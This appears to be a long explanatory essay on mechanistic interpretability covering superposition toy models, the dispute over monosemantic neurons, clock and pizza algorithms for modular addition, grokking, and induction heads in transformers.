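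"Distributed code", a term from neuroscience, is looser than "superposition". Suppose a network must represent sixteen objects, made from four shapes and four colours. It could use one neuron for each shape and one for each colour, so that two neurons together identify a red triangle. This code is distributed, but it has no superposition because it represents eight features in eight dimensions. The network could instead give each object its own on-off pattern over four neurons. Elhage and colleagues count this second code as superposition, and it works only if objects rarely appear together.

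Data can be compressed without being sparse. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the data vary most and discards the rest, and the toy network does the same with dense features. Compression can also be nonlinear. For example, a single number could store 0.3 and 0.72 as 0.372, with the first value in the first digit and the second in the remaining digits. Features don't have directions in such a code, and Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks use codes like this widely.

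Results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, suggest that at a fixed sparsity the number of recoverable features grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Lecturers often motivate superposition with the fact that the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but this overstates how many features a network can use.

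### What the exercise takes for granted

The largest assumption is that someone already knows the features, but nobody knows them for a language model. One response is to learn the directions from activations with a sparse autoencoder. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported that this method recovered the true features of a toy dataset almost perfectly, but that their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive.

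The basic model also assumes that features are independent, but in text and images they aren't. Fur, ears and eyes, for example, tend to appear together. This should affect how features are arranged, since in the pentagon table two active neighbours give an error of 0.038 and two active non-neighbours give 0.338. When Elhage and colleagues made features co-occur, training tended to give them orthogonal directions. When there wasn't room for that, it placed them side by side, and with even less room it merged them into one direction. Features that never occurred together tended to end up opposite each other.

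Superposition still occurs when features are correlated, but its tidy geometry changes. Within one bundle of related features, the directions can be almost orthogonal even if the network as a whole has a lot of superposition. A dataset about a single subject could therefore mislead students into thinking a model has much less superposition than it does.

Circular features cause a different problem, because the amount of superposition depends on how we count them. The months of the year could lie on a circle in two dimensions, with December next to January. If we count them as twelve separate features, each has a dimensionality of 2/12 and neighbours overlap by 0.87, which is extreme superposition. If we count them as one two-dimensional feature, the activations are identical but there's no superposition, because the circle fills exactly two dimensions. The overlap may well be useful to a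 network, since January is close to February. The modular-addition transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed does represent numbers on circles. In a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers care more about whether representations add and scale linearly than about whether every feature is one-dimensional, and they expect most current methods to adapt to features with several dimensions. I expect the toy model's basic trade-off to adapt too, but not its feature counts.

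The last assumption is that the network only has to reproduce its input. The absolute-value experiment shows that superposition can survive some computation, though absolute value is computed on each feature separately and real circuits combine features. Computation also makes a network's weights harder to read. In the pentagon, $W^\top W$ has an entry of 0.31 linking features 1 and 2, although nothing in the task connects them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study such spurious connections in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out that even a perfect list of features wouldn't remove them, because the features still have to interact through a space with too few dimensions. They trained a one-layer transformer to look for such weights outside a purely artificial task.

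### Do large models look like this?

One argument that language models use superposition comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls regularly as the model grows. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) shows that superposition can make loss fall as a power of model size for many kinds of data. This is plausible because two random unit vectors in $m$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so doubling the width halves the typical squared interference. The evidence is indirect, since other theories also predict power laws, and the paper concludes only that superposition may help explain the ones in language models.

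The main challenge came in October 2026 from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata went back to InceptionV1, the image model in which researchers had found the best-known polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata also re-examined the circuit that had introduced superposition to the field. In that circuit, a car feature had seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons for later layers to recover, but Cammarata found that no later neuron reads that combination.

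For language models, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent mixing to neurons that come to detect related patterns during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The audits are preliminary, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the auditor includes. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

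The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its blocks of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks raised the loss by just 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

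inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A neuron can be easy to describe while the full computation remains far too large to follow. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity also came from the way the model sorts tokens before they arrive. Elhage and colleagues had predicted less superposition in this type of model, so it's a favourable place to look for clean neurons.

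Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons output. It reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two inputs that look unrelated, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. The paper also reports that facts usually depend on many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact.

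### Where the two sides conflict

None of this changes the pentagon arithmetic, which shows that overlap lowers the loss when features are sparse and dimensions are scarce. The dispute is about whether MLP neurons in real models meet those conditions, and Cammarata's argument somewhat weakens the case that they do. Elhage and colleagues said their best validation was the toy model's agreement with observations of polysemantic neurons. If bad architecture and weak tools explain many of those observations, they no longer count as evidence for superposition.

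The Goodfire results on strong activations are less decisive, because in the absolute-value network, too, the strongest activations had one meaning and the weak ones were mixed. Finding related concepts in the same neuron is also inconclusive, because correlation between features affects which ones share space in the toy models.

Shone and Dunlap's result is harder to reconcile with the absolute-value network. Each neuron's output vector is fixed, so a neuron that serves two unrelated features would write to both whenever it fires. Real neurons apparently seldom do this, at least as far as the readout tool can detect. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features.

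In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream has much more need for compression and partly because overlap everywhere would create too much noise. The size of GPT-2 small supports the first reason. Its 12 layers have 3,072 MLP neurons each, and all 36,864 write to a stream with 768 dimensions. If even a tenth of those neurons write distinct features, the stream holds several times more features than dimensions. Neurons without superposition would therefore make superposition in the stream more likely. The original toy model, which has no nonlinearity in its hidden layer, resembles the stream most.

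## A learned algorithm in modular addition

A transformer trained on modular addition has to compute something, unlike the toy superposition network, which only has to copy its input. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, three hours after 10 is 1. Nanda and colleagues worked out how one transformer does this in enough detail to write the procedure as formulas. Later work supports the beginning and end of their account but disputes the middle.

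### Grokking

The task first attracted attention because of how networks learn it. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of operations such as addition and division. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. In one run, on division modulo 97 with half the table as training data, the network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. It barely improved on the held-out examples until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Generalising long after fitting the training data is called grokking.

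The delay depends on the amount of data. When the network trained on 25–30% of the table for permutations of five objects, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights during training, greatly reduced the amount of data needed.

Grokking is a sudden jump in test accuracy during training, and a student who sees it still has to examine the network's internals to find out which algorithm the final network runs. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and also removed it from algorithmic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression.

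### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues used the modulus 113, which gives 12,769 possible input pairs, and trained a model on about 3,800 of them. Test accuracy came close to 100% after roughly 10,000 passes through the training data.

Imagine the numbers from 0 to 112 evenly spaced around a circle, so that 113 lands back on 0. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, and the wrap-around takes care of itself. The transformer uses several such circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, each step from one number to the next covers $k/113$ of a full turn. With $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, the proposed algorithm for $x + y$ is:

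1. The embedding turns $x$ into $\cos(w_k x)$ and $\sin(w_k x)$, and does the same for $y$, for a handful of frequencies.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply and combine these to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

$$\cos(w_k(x+y)) = \cos(w_k x)\cos(w_k y) - \sin(w_k x)\sin(w_k y)$$
$$\sin(w_k(x+y)) = \sin(w_k x)\cos(w_k y) + \cos(w_k x)\sin(w_k y)$$

3. The output weights compare that angle with the angle of every candidate answer $z$, and add up the results over the frequencies:

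$$\mathrm{score}(z) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(x+y-z)}{113}\right)$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $z$ is the correct answer. The last step is linear because the sines and cosines of $z$ are constants that the network can store in its weights. The second step multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, which a linear layer can't do.

### 100 + 50 = 37

Since 150 − 113 = 37, the correct answer to 100 + 50 is 37. One of the frequencies in the trained network was $k = 14$. On that circle, 100 sits at 140.2° and 50 at 70.1°. Their cosines are −0.768 and 0.341, and their sines are 0.640 and 0.940. The identities give

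$$\cos: (-0.768)(0.341) - (0.640)(0.940) \approx -0.864$$
$$\sin: (0.640)(0.341) + (-0.768)(0.940) \approx -0.504$$

which is the point at 210.3°. The number 37 sits at exactly this angle, because 14 × 37 = 518 leaves a remainder of 66 after division by 113, and 66/113 of a turn is 210.3°.

One circle would be enough if the arithmetic were perfectly precise, but on this circle 45 is only 3.2° from the correct answer, 37, so it scores 0.998, almost the same as 37. Every other single frequency has the same problem with a different pair of wrong answers. The trained network used five frequencies, and the table shows what each contributes if all have equal weight.

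| Candidate $z$ | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 53 and 21, and both score far below the correct one. Suppose a confident prediction requires a gap of 10 between the top two logits. With one frequency, the network would have to multiply the scores by about 6,500, but with these five, a factor of about 4 is enough. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it should favour several frequencies.

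McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that the number of random frequencies needed for a comfortable gap grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and found that the counts in their trained networks followed that curve. They compare the procedure to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several smaller divisors. Here, frequency 14 narrows the answer to 37 and the numbers spaced 8 apart on either side of it, such as 21, 29, 45 and 53. Each of the other four frequencies allows a different set, and only 37 scores well on all five.

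### Evidence from the trained network

A Fourier transform breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to the embedding matrix, only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably large, and later parts of the network used 5 of those. Students can repeat this check in a few lines of code, and the contrast with an untrained network should be obvious. The check shows periodic structure in the embedding matrix, but doesn't show that the network uses it.

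The weights from the MLP neurons to the logits provide stronger evidence. They consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Waves in $x + y$, which the algorithm predicts, explained 93–98% of the variance in the neurons' activations along those directions. The score formula explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

The researchers then used ablations to test whether these pieces matter. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the roughly 4.73 expected from guessing uniformly among 113 answers. Removing everything except the five frequencies from the logits lowered the loss by 70%. This supports the account, since it suggests that whatever the formulas leave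 out is mostly noise. But the original loss was already tiny, so such a drop need not change any answers.

### Two measures of progress

Once the five frequencies are known, researchers can check when during training the network began to use them. Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures for this, quantities that change gradually before a sudden change in performance. *Restricted loss* is the loss when the logits keep only a constant and the waves in $x + y$ at the five key frequencies, and it falls as the general algorithm improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data after removing those frequencies. A memorised table should be spread over many frequencies and survive the removal, so excluded loss rises when the network comes to depend on the general algorithm even for examples it has already memorised.

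| Phase | Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The sudden improvement therefore comes after thousands of steps of gradual change, when the general algorithm is largely in place and weight decay is removing the memorised answers that interfere with it. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, these networks didn't grok at all. This probably isn't true of all networks, because Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their division example.

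The measures can't predict when an unfamiliar network will grok, because computing them requires the key frequencies of the fully trained network. They also don't necessarily work for other tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) measured how concentrated a network's frequencies are and how strongly its weights favour either sines or cosines. Frequency concentration tracked progress well for modular addition, while the bias towards sines or cosines did so for multiplication.

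### Clock or pizza?

The evidence so far gives less insight into how the network carries out the multiplication. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found an alternative algorithm that does not need it. They called the algorithm above the "clock" and the alternative the "pizza", because the alternative uses points inside the circle as well as on its edge.

A pizza network averages the two embedding vectors. On the $k = 14$ circle, the midpoint between 100 and 50 lies at 105.1°, and doubling that angle gives 210.3°, the right answer again. Doubling an angle sounds like another multiplication, but $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The score from one circle becomes

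$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(x-y)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(x+y-z))$$

The new first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 100 and 50, it's 0.82. For 52 and 48, which are almost opposite each other on this circle, it's only 0.01, so the circle contributes almost nothing to the answer. The same pair has a factor of 0.73 on the $k = 35$ circle, so a pizza network has a second reason to use several frequencies.

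Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the algorithms apart, since only the pizza algorithm's logits should depend on the distance between the inputs. They trained networks on addition modulo 59. In a network with uniform attention, the logits depended strongly on that distance. After the researchers isolated a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. In a network with ordinary attention, the logits depended much less on distance. As the researchers moved gradually from uniform to ordinary attention, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm.

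Many networks did neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings, and the share was 6–12% in deeper ones. The test for a circle was strict, but some of the embeddings that failed it were clearly lines or three-dimensional curves. A student whose network doesn't produce neat circles may have done nothing wrong.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on the clock, concluding that it is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally in practice. They studied a clock network and a pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues, grouping the neurons by frequency and examining each group's values before the ReLU. In both networks these values formed a flat disc, the shape a pizza produces. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, with almost no difference between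 uniform and ordinary attention.

McCracken and colleagues assume that each first-layer neuron receives a wave in $x$ plus a wave in $y$, with no product of the two, and they found this to be a good approximation. Nanda and colleagues had described the neurons with formulas that contain products. Both descriptions can be right, because Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons after the ReLU, and applying a ReLU to a sum of waves creates products. But they also found approximate products in two of the four attention heads, which is harder to reconcile with the new account.

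I think the newer work makes it unlikely that attention does most of the multiplying. Zhong and colleagues measured a difference in the outputs that still needs an explanation, even if it is no longer evidence that the networks run separate algorithms. None of this changes the roles of the five frequencies or the final comparison with each candidate. Removing frequencies could not have settled the dispute, because clock and pizza networks depend on them equally.

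Circular representations also appear outside transformers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the same kind of frequencies in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time, and confirmed by intervening on the weights that these frequencies matter for accuracy.

### When the numbers are permutations

The numbers in modular addition form a group, a set whose elements can be combined, and each combination undone, according to a few rules. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group, called $S_5$, in which the order of the two inputs matters. Two teams studied networks trained to combine these rearrangements and reached different conclusions.

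In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that the network represents each element as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Modular addition would be the special case in which the matrices are rotations. Stander and colleagues repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and found neurons that sort rearrangements into classes, such as all those that move object 2 to position 4. In their account, the network finds the answer by combining many such classifications.

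In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that Chughtai's and Stander's teams had correctly described individual neurons but hadn't fully explained how the neurons work together. The matrices that Chughtai's team noticed rearrange a small set of vectors stored in the weights, and this rearrangement also produces the classes that Stander's team saw. This also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional set of matrices more often than another, since the first needs at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100.

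Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning each into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without running it on every input. Understanding a network should make such shortcuts possible. For 45 of 100 networks trained on $S_5$, the new explanation gave a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. The class-based explanation gave no guarantee for any network, but this doesn't prove it wrong, because the program built from it may have been too conservative. The new explanation also gave no guarantee for about half the networks, and inspection showed that many of those did work differently from what it describes.

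They also repeated Stander and colleagues' causal interventions, this time on a network that the class-based explanation couldn't fit, and the results went in the same direction as before. An ablation that comes out as predicted is therefore weak support for an explanation when a wrong explanation would lead to the same result.

Theorists have since tried to explain why these structures appear. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the Fourier analysis of training from modular addition to all finite groups, using matrices in place of single frequencies.

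### Addition in language models

A language model has to produce the ordinary sum, but finding its last digit is addition modulo 10. The last digit of 36 + 59, for example, depends only on the 6 and the 9.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers below 100. The models' accuracy ranged from 77% to 98%. They found that the models represent a number as a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The period-10 circle, for example, encodes the last digit.

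To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers fitted a nine-component helix to its activations and patched the fitted values into runs with a different first number. This raised the correct answer's logit by 7.2 on average, compared with 8.3 for the real activations. Patching in only the nine directions along which the activations varied most raised it by 6.1, and a polynomial fit raised it by 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, carry the helices for the two numbers to the final position. MLPs in layers 14–18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

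This is good evidence that the models use periodic representations of numbers. The evidence for the clock algorithm is weaker, because Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the trigonometric step that turns two helices into one. Researchers still disagree about the same step in the one-layer transformer, where they can inspect every weight. Kantamneni and Tegmark also acknowledge that the clock may be only one of several methods the models use.

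Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, and concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and slightly raise the logits of suitable answers. One neuron in Llama3-8B, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough for most of that model's arithmetic, and 91% of these neurons fitted at least one of the researchers' categories of heuristic.

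Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that matched its pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. Removing neurons from several relevant types at once reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of unrelated neurons. In saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics developed gradually, with no sign that they replaced an earlier mechanism.

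The two accounts partly overlap. A neuron that activates when the first number is even follows a pattern with period 2, and one that activates for a range of results could be responding to the helix's linear component or its long-period circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the important individual neurons in GPT-J follow the same periods as the helix. Nikankin and colleagues agree that periodic features contribute, but regard them as part of a larger mechanism. The accounts still differ on whether the neurons jointly compute one representation of the sum or mostly promote particular answers independently. The helix for $x + y$ supports the first view, at least in GPT-J, but it accounted for less of the behaviour in Llama3.1-8B.

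Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how interpretable features combine into circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a reader's review of the paper, the model adds with features that resemble entries in a lookup table. One feature responds when the inputs end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. Adding last digits is addition modulo 10, and a table for it needs only 100 entries, compared with 12,769 for the modulus 113. The smaller table may be easy enough to memorise that a language model has little need for trigonometry at this step.

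How a model splits numbers into tokens also matters. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied models that read a number such as 226 as a single token, as did Nikankin and colleagues. Gemma-2-9B reads each digit separately, so it needs a further mechanism to combine them.

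## Induction heads as a first circuit

Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a language model is likely to continue with "sat". It can do this without any knowledge of cats, by finding the earlier "cat" and repeating the word that followed. An induction head is an attention head that does this with arbitrary tokens. After A B … A, it raises the logit of B. It is the first circuit many students find in a transformer trained on ordinary text.

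*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice. From each token in the second copy, the head must attend to the token that came next in the first copy (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). This definition doesn't specify how the head finds the right position. In the small models where researchers first worked out the mechanism, two heads in different layers produce this behaviour together, but other models can produce it differently.

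### Two heads and four tokens

Suppose the input is "plum desk owl plum", with one token per word. If the pattern repeats, the next token is "desk".

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and copies that token's identity. The stream at "desk" now also contains a mark that means "the token before me was plum".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the final "plum" forms a query that matches this mark. Only "desk" carries it, so most of the attention goes there.
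3. The head copies the identity of "desk" to the final position, which raises the logit for "desk".

One ordinary layer isn't enough to form an induction head, because an attention score depends only on the streams at two positions, and before the first layer the stream at "desk" holds nothing about "plum". Olsson and colleagues tested this reasoning by letting each head mix every key with the key from the previous position. With this change, one-layer models became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens, an improvement that ordinary one-layer models never showed.

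The same steps can be written with a head's query-key (QK) and output-value (OV) matrices. Before scaling, the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$, and a head that attends fully to position $j$ writes $W_{OV}\,x_j$. Leaving out positional information and writing $e$ for a token's embedding, the stream at "desk" after the previous-token head is

$$x_{\text{desk}} = e_{\text{desk}} + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\,e_{\text{plum}}$$

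and the induction head's score from the final "plum" to "desk" includes the term

$$e_{\text{plum}}^\top\; W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\,W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\; e_{\text{plum}}$$

For the position of "owl", the last factor would be $e_{\text{desk}}$ instead. The circuit works if the product of the two middle matrices gives a high score when the same token is on both sides and a low score otherwise.

To check that the head copies, a student can multiply the embedding, OV and unembedding matrices. The result is a table of how much attending to each token raises the logit of each output token, with each token's effect on its own logit on the diagonal. The diagonal entries and the eigenvalues have the same sum, so mostly positive eigenvalues suggest that the head copies.

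Two attention heads compose when the later one uses the earlier one's output. In this circuit, the earlier head's output enters the induction head's keys, which is called K-composition. In Q-composition it enters the queries, and in V-composition it enters the values.

GPT-2 appears to have a second mechanism, which uses Q-composition. An earlier head attends from the final "plum" to the first one and copies its position, 1. The induction head turns this into a query for position 2, which holds "desk". A student who has learned only the K-composition version could look for a previous-token head in GPT-2 and miss this second mechanism.

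The two heads are also easy to mix up. *Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024), a course chapter by two Northeastern students, first describes the previous-token head as the one that finds where a token appeared before. The induction head does that, while the previous-token head only attends one position back. The chapter's later, more technical explanation is correct.

### Writing the weights by hand

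In Anthropic's exercises in the Transformer Circuits Thread, students fill in the matrices themselves. The first exercise has a residual stream of 16 dimensions and two heads, in successive layers, that both attend to the previous token. The first head copies dimensions 0–3 into dimensions 8–11. The second copies three dimensions that the first head did not use and one that it wrote. This last dimension carries information from two tokens back, so the pair uses one-eighth of its capacity for a "virtual" head formed through V-composition.

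Students then build the GPT-2 mechanism. They need a head that attends to tokens like the current one but avoids the current token, which would otherwise be its own best match. They also need to turn "position $n$" into "position $n+1$". If sines and cosines encode the position, each pair is a point on a circle, and moving one token forward means multiplying by

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\alpha & -\sin\alpha\\ \sin\alpha & \cos\alpha\end{pmatrix}$$

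where $\alpha$ is the angle between neighbouring positions. This is the angle addition from the modular-addition network, but the amount added is always 1, so a fixed matrix can do it without multiplying two inputs.

The last exercise is the K-composition version, for models whose position encoding doesn't let a head copy positions in this way. Students who write it out have to decide which dimensions the first head writes to and which ones the second head reads, a step they could skip if they only drew a diagram with arrows. They shouldn't expect to find neat rows of ones and zeros in a trained model, because, as the exercise's solutions point out, rotating a head's queries and keys together leaves its behaviour unchanged.

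### Finding the heads in a notebook

In a typical notebook the order is reversed, and students start from behaviour and work towards the weights.

| Step | Typical result | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Feed the model a random sequence twice | Loss is high in the first half and falls sharply in the second | The model copies from its context, since no memorised phrase could help |
| Score every head's attention | A few heads attend to the token after the earlier copy | Which heads might be responsible |
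| Apply direct logit attribution | Some of these heads raise the correct logit | Whether they copy what they attend to |
| Ablate the heads | Loss in the second half rises more than after ablating random heads | Whether the model depends on them |
| Multiply out the weights | The heads compose with an earlier head, and their OV matrices copy | How they find and copy the token |

A useful reference point for the first step is a loss of about 10.8, the result of guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Choosing the random tokens takes some care. According to a notebook for the Penzai library, Gemma 2B tends to handle uniformly random tokens poorly because it was trained on natural text. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) avoid rarely trained tokens by shuffling the tokens of real documents.

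If the sequence has $s$ tokens before it repeats, and $A_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, the score for a head is

$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

A high score appears on a heatmap as a diagonal stripe $s-1$ positions back. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores from 0.87 to 0.98 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance.

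A head can score high without copying anything. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a model with much less incentive to copy. Six of its ten highest-scoring heads lowered the correct token's logit, compared with two of the top ten in a normally trained model.

Ablation can also give unclear results. When *Reading Without a Reader* removed the top head from each model, copying clearly worsened in two Pythia models and one other, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer impaired copying at least as much. Backup heads may explain the weak GPT-2 result. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) removed a group of GPT-2 small's heads, including all five known induction heads, and eliminated 94.7% of the model's copying ability.

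Wang chose that group from the weights alone, using a composition score. For an earlier head's OV matrix $W$ and the later head's matrix $R$ (its QK matrix, in the case of K-composition), the score is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert W\rVert}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the two matrices had random orientations, $C^2$ would average $1/d$, which puts chance at about 0.036 in GPT-2 small. The strongest scores between heads picked out the known induction circuits without any example text. A high score only means that one head could read another's output, so students still need activations or ablations to show that it does.

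In *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, a student reports spending only about eight hours on the exercise, mostly on ARENA's course material.

### The larger claim

Induction heads became famous because Olsson and colleagues suggested that these heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights. Some researchers measure it as few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers after a few examples, as in "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". Olsson and colleagues instead measured how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

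"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models. Induction heads formed early in training, during the same short period when the loss at later tokens abruptly improved. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced the improvement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that copied random tokens also did more abstract work. One attended to the matching word while the model translated between English, French and German.

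"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" grades its own evidence. For the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, it rates the evidence as strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational in large models, for which it had no ablations. It describes the case as preliminary and warns that other kinds of composition might form at the same time in larger models. A course that presents the claim as established leaves out this caution.

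### Few-shot learning without induction heads

The main rival explanation, from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), is that certain heads seem to carry a summary of the task, such as "give the capital". To find these function-vector heads, researchers average each head's output over many prompts for one task, insert the average into a prompt with scrambled answers, and check whether the correct answer becomes more likely.

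In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more, and the gap grew with model size. In the initial test, removing induction heads also did more harm than removing random heads, but some heads scored highly as both kinds. When the researchers kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads.

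The loss at later tokens gave a different result. In models larger than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this loss more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models got larger. Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from using the same name for two different measurements.

This is good evidence against the broad claim, but it doesn't rule out a looser kind of matching. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* found heads that behave like induction heads on few-shot prompts but not on repeated random tokens, so the standard classroom test would not detect them.

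Feucht and colleagues found a looser kind of induction head in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When a model is about to copy "waxwing", which a tokenizer might split into "w", "ax" and "wing", a token-level induction head attends to the next fragment, while a concept-level head attends to the end of the whole word and copies its meaning. Removing token-level heads from Llama-2-7B ruined its ability to copy nonsense but left translation intact. Removing concept-level heads damaged its ability to translate and to produce synonyms and antonyms.

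With 32 token-level heads removed, the same model paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat. After the same treatment, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

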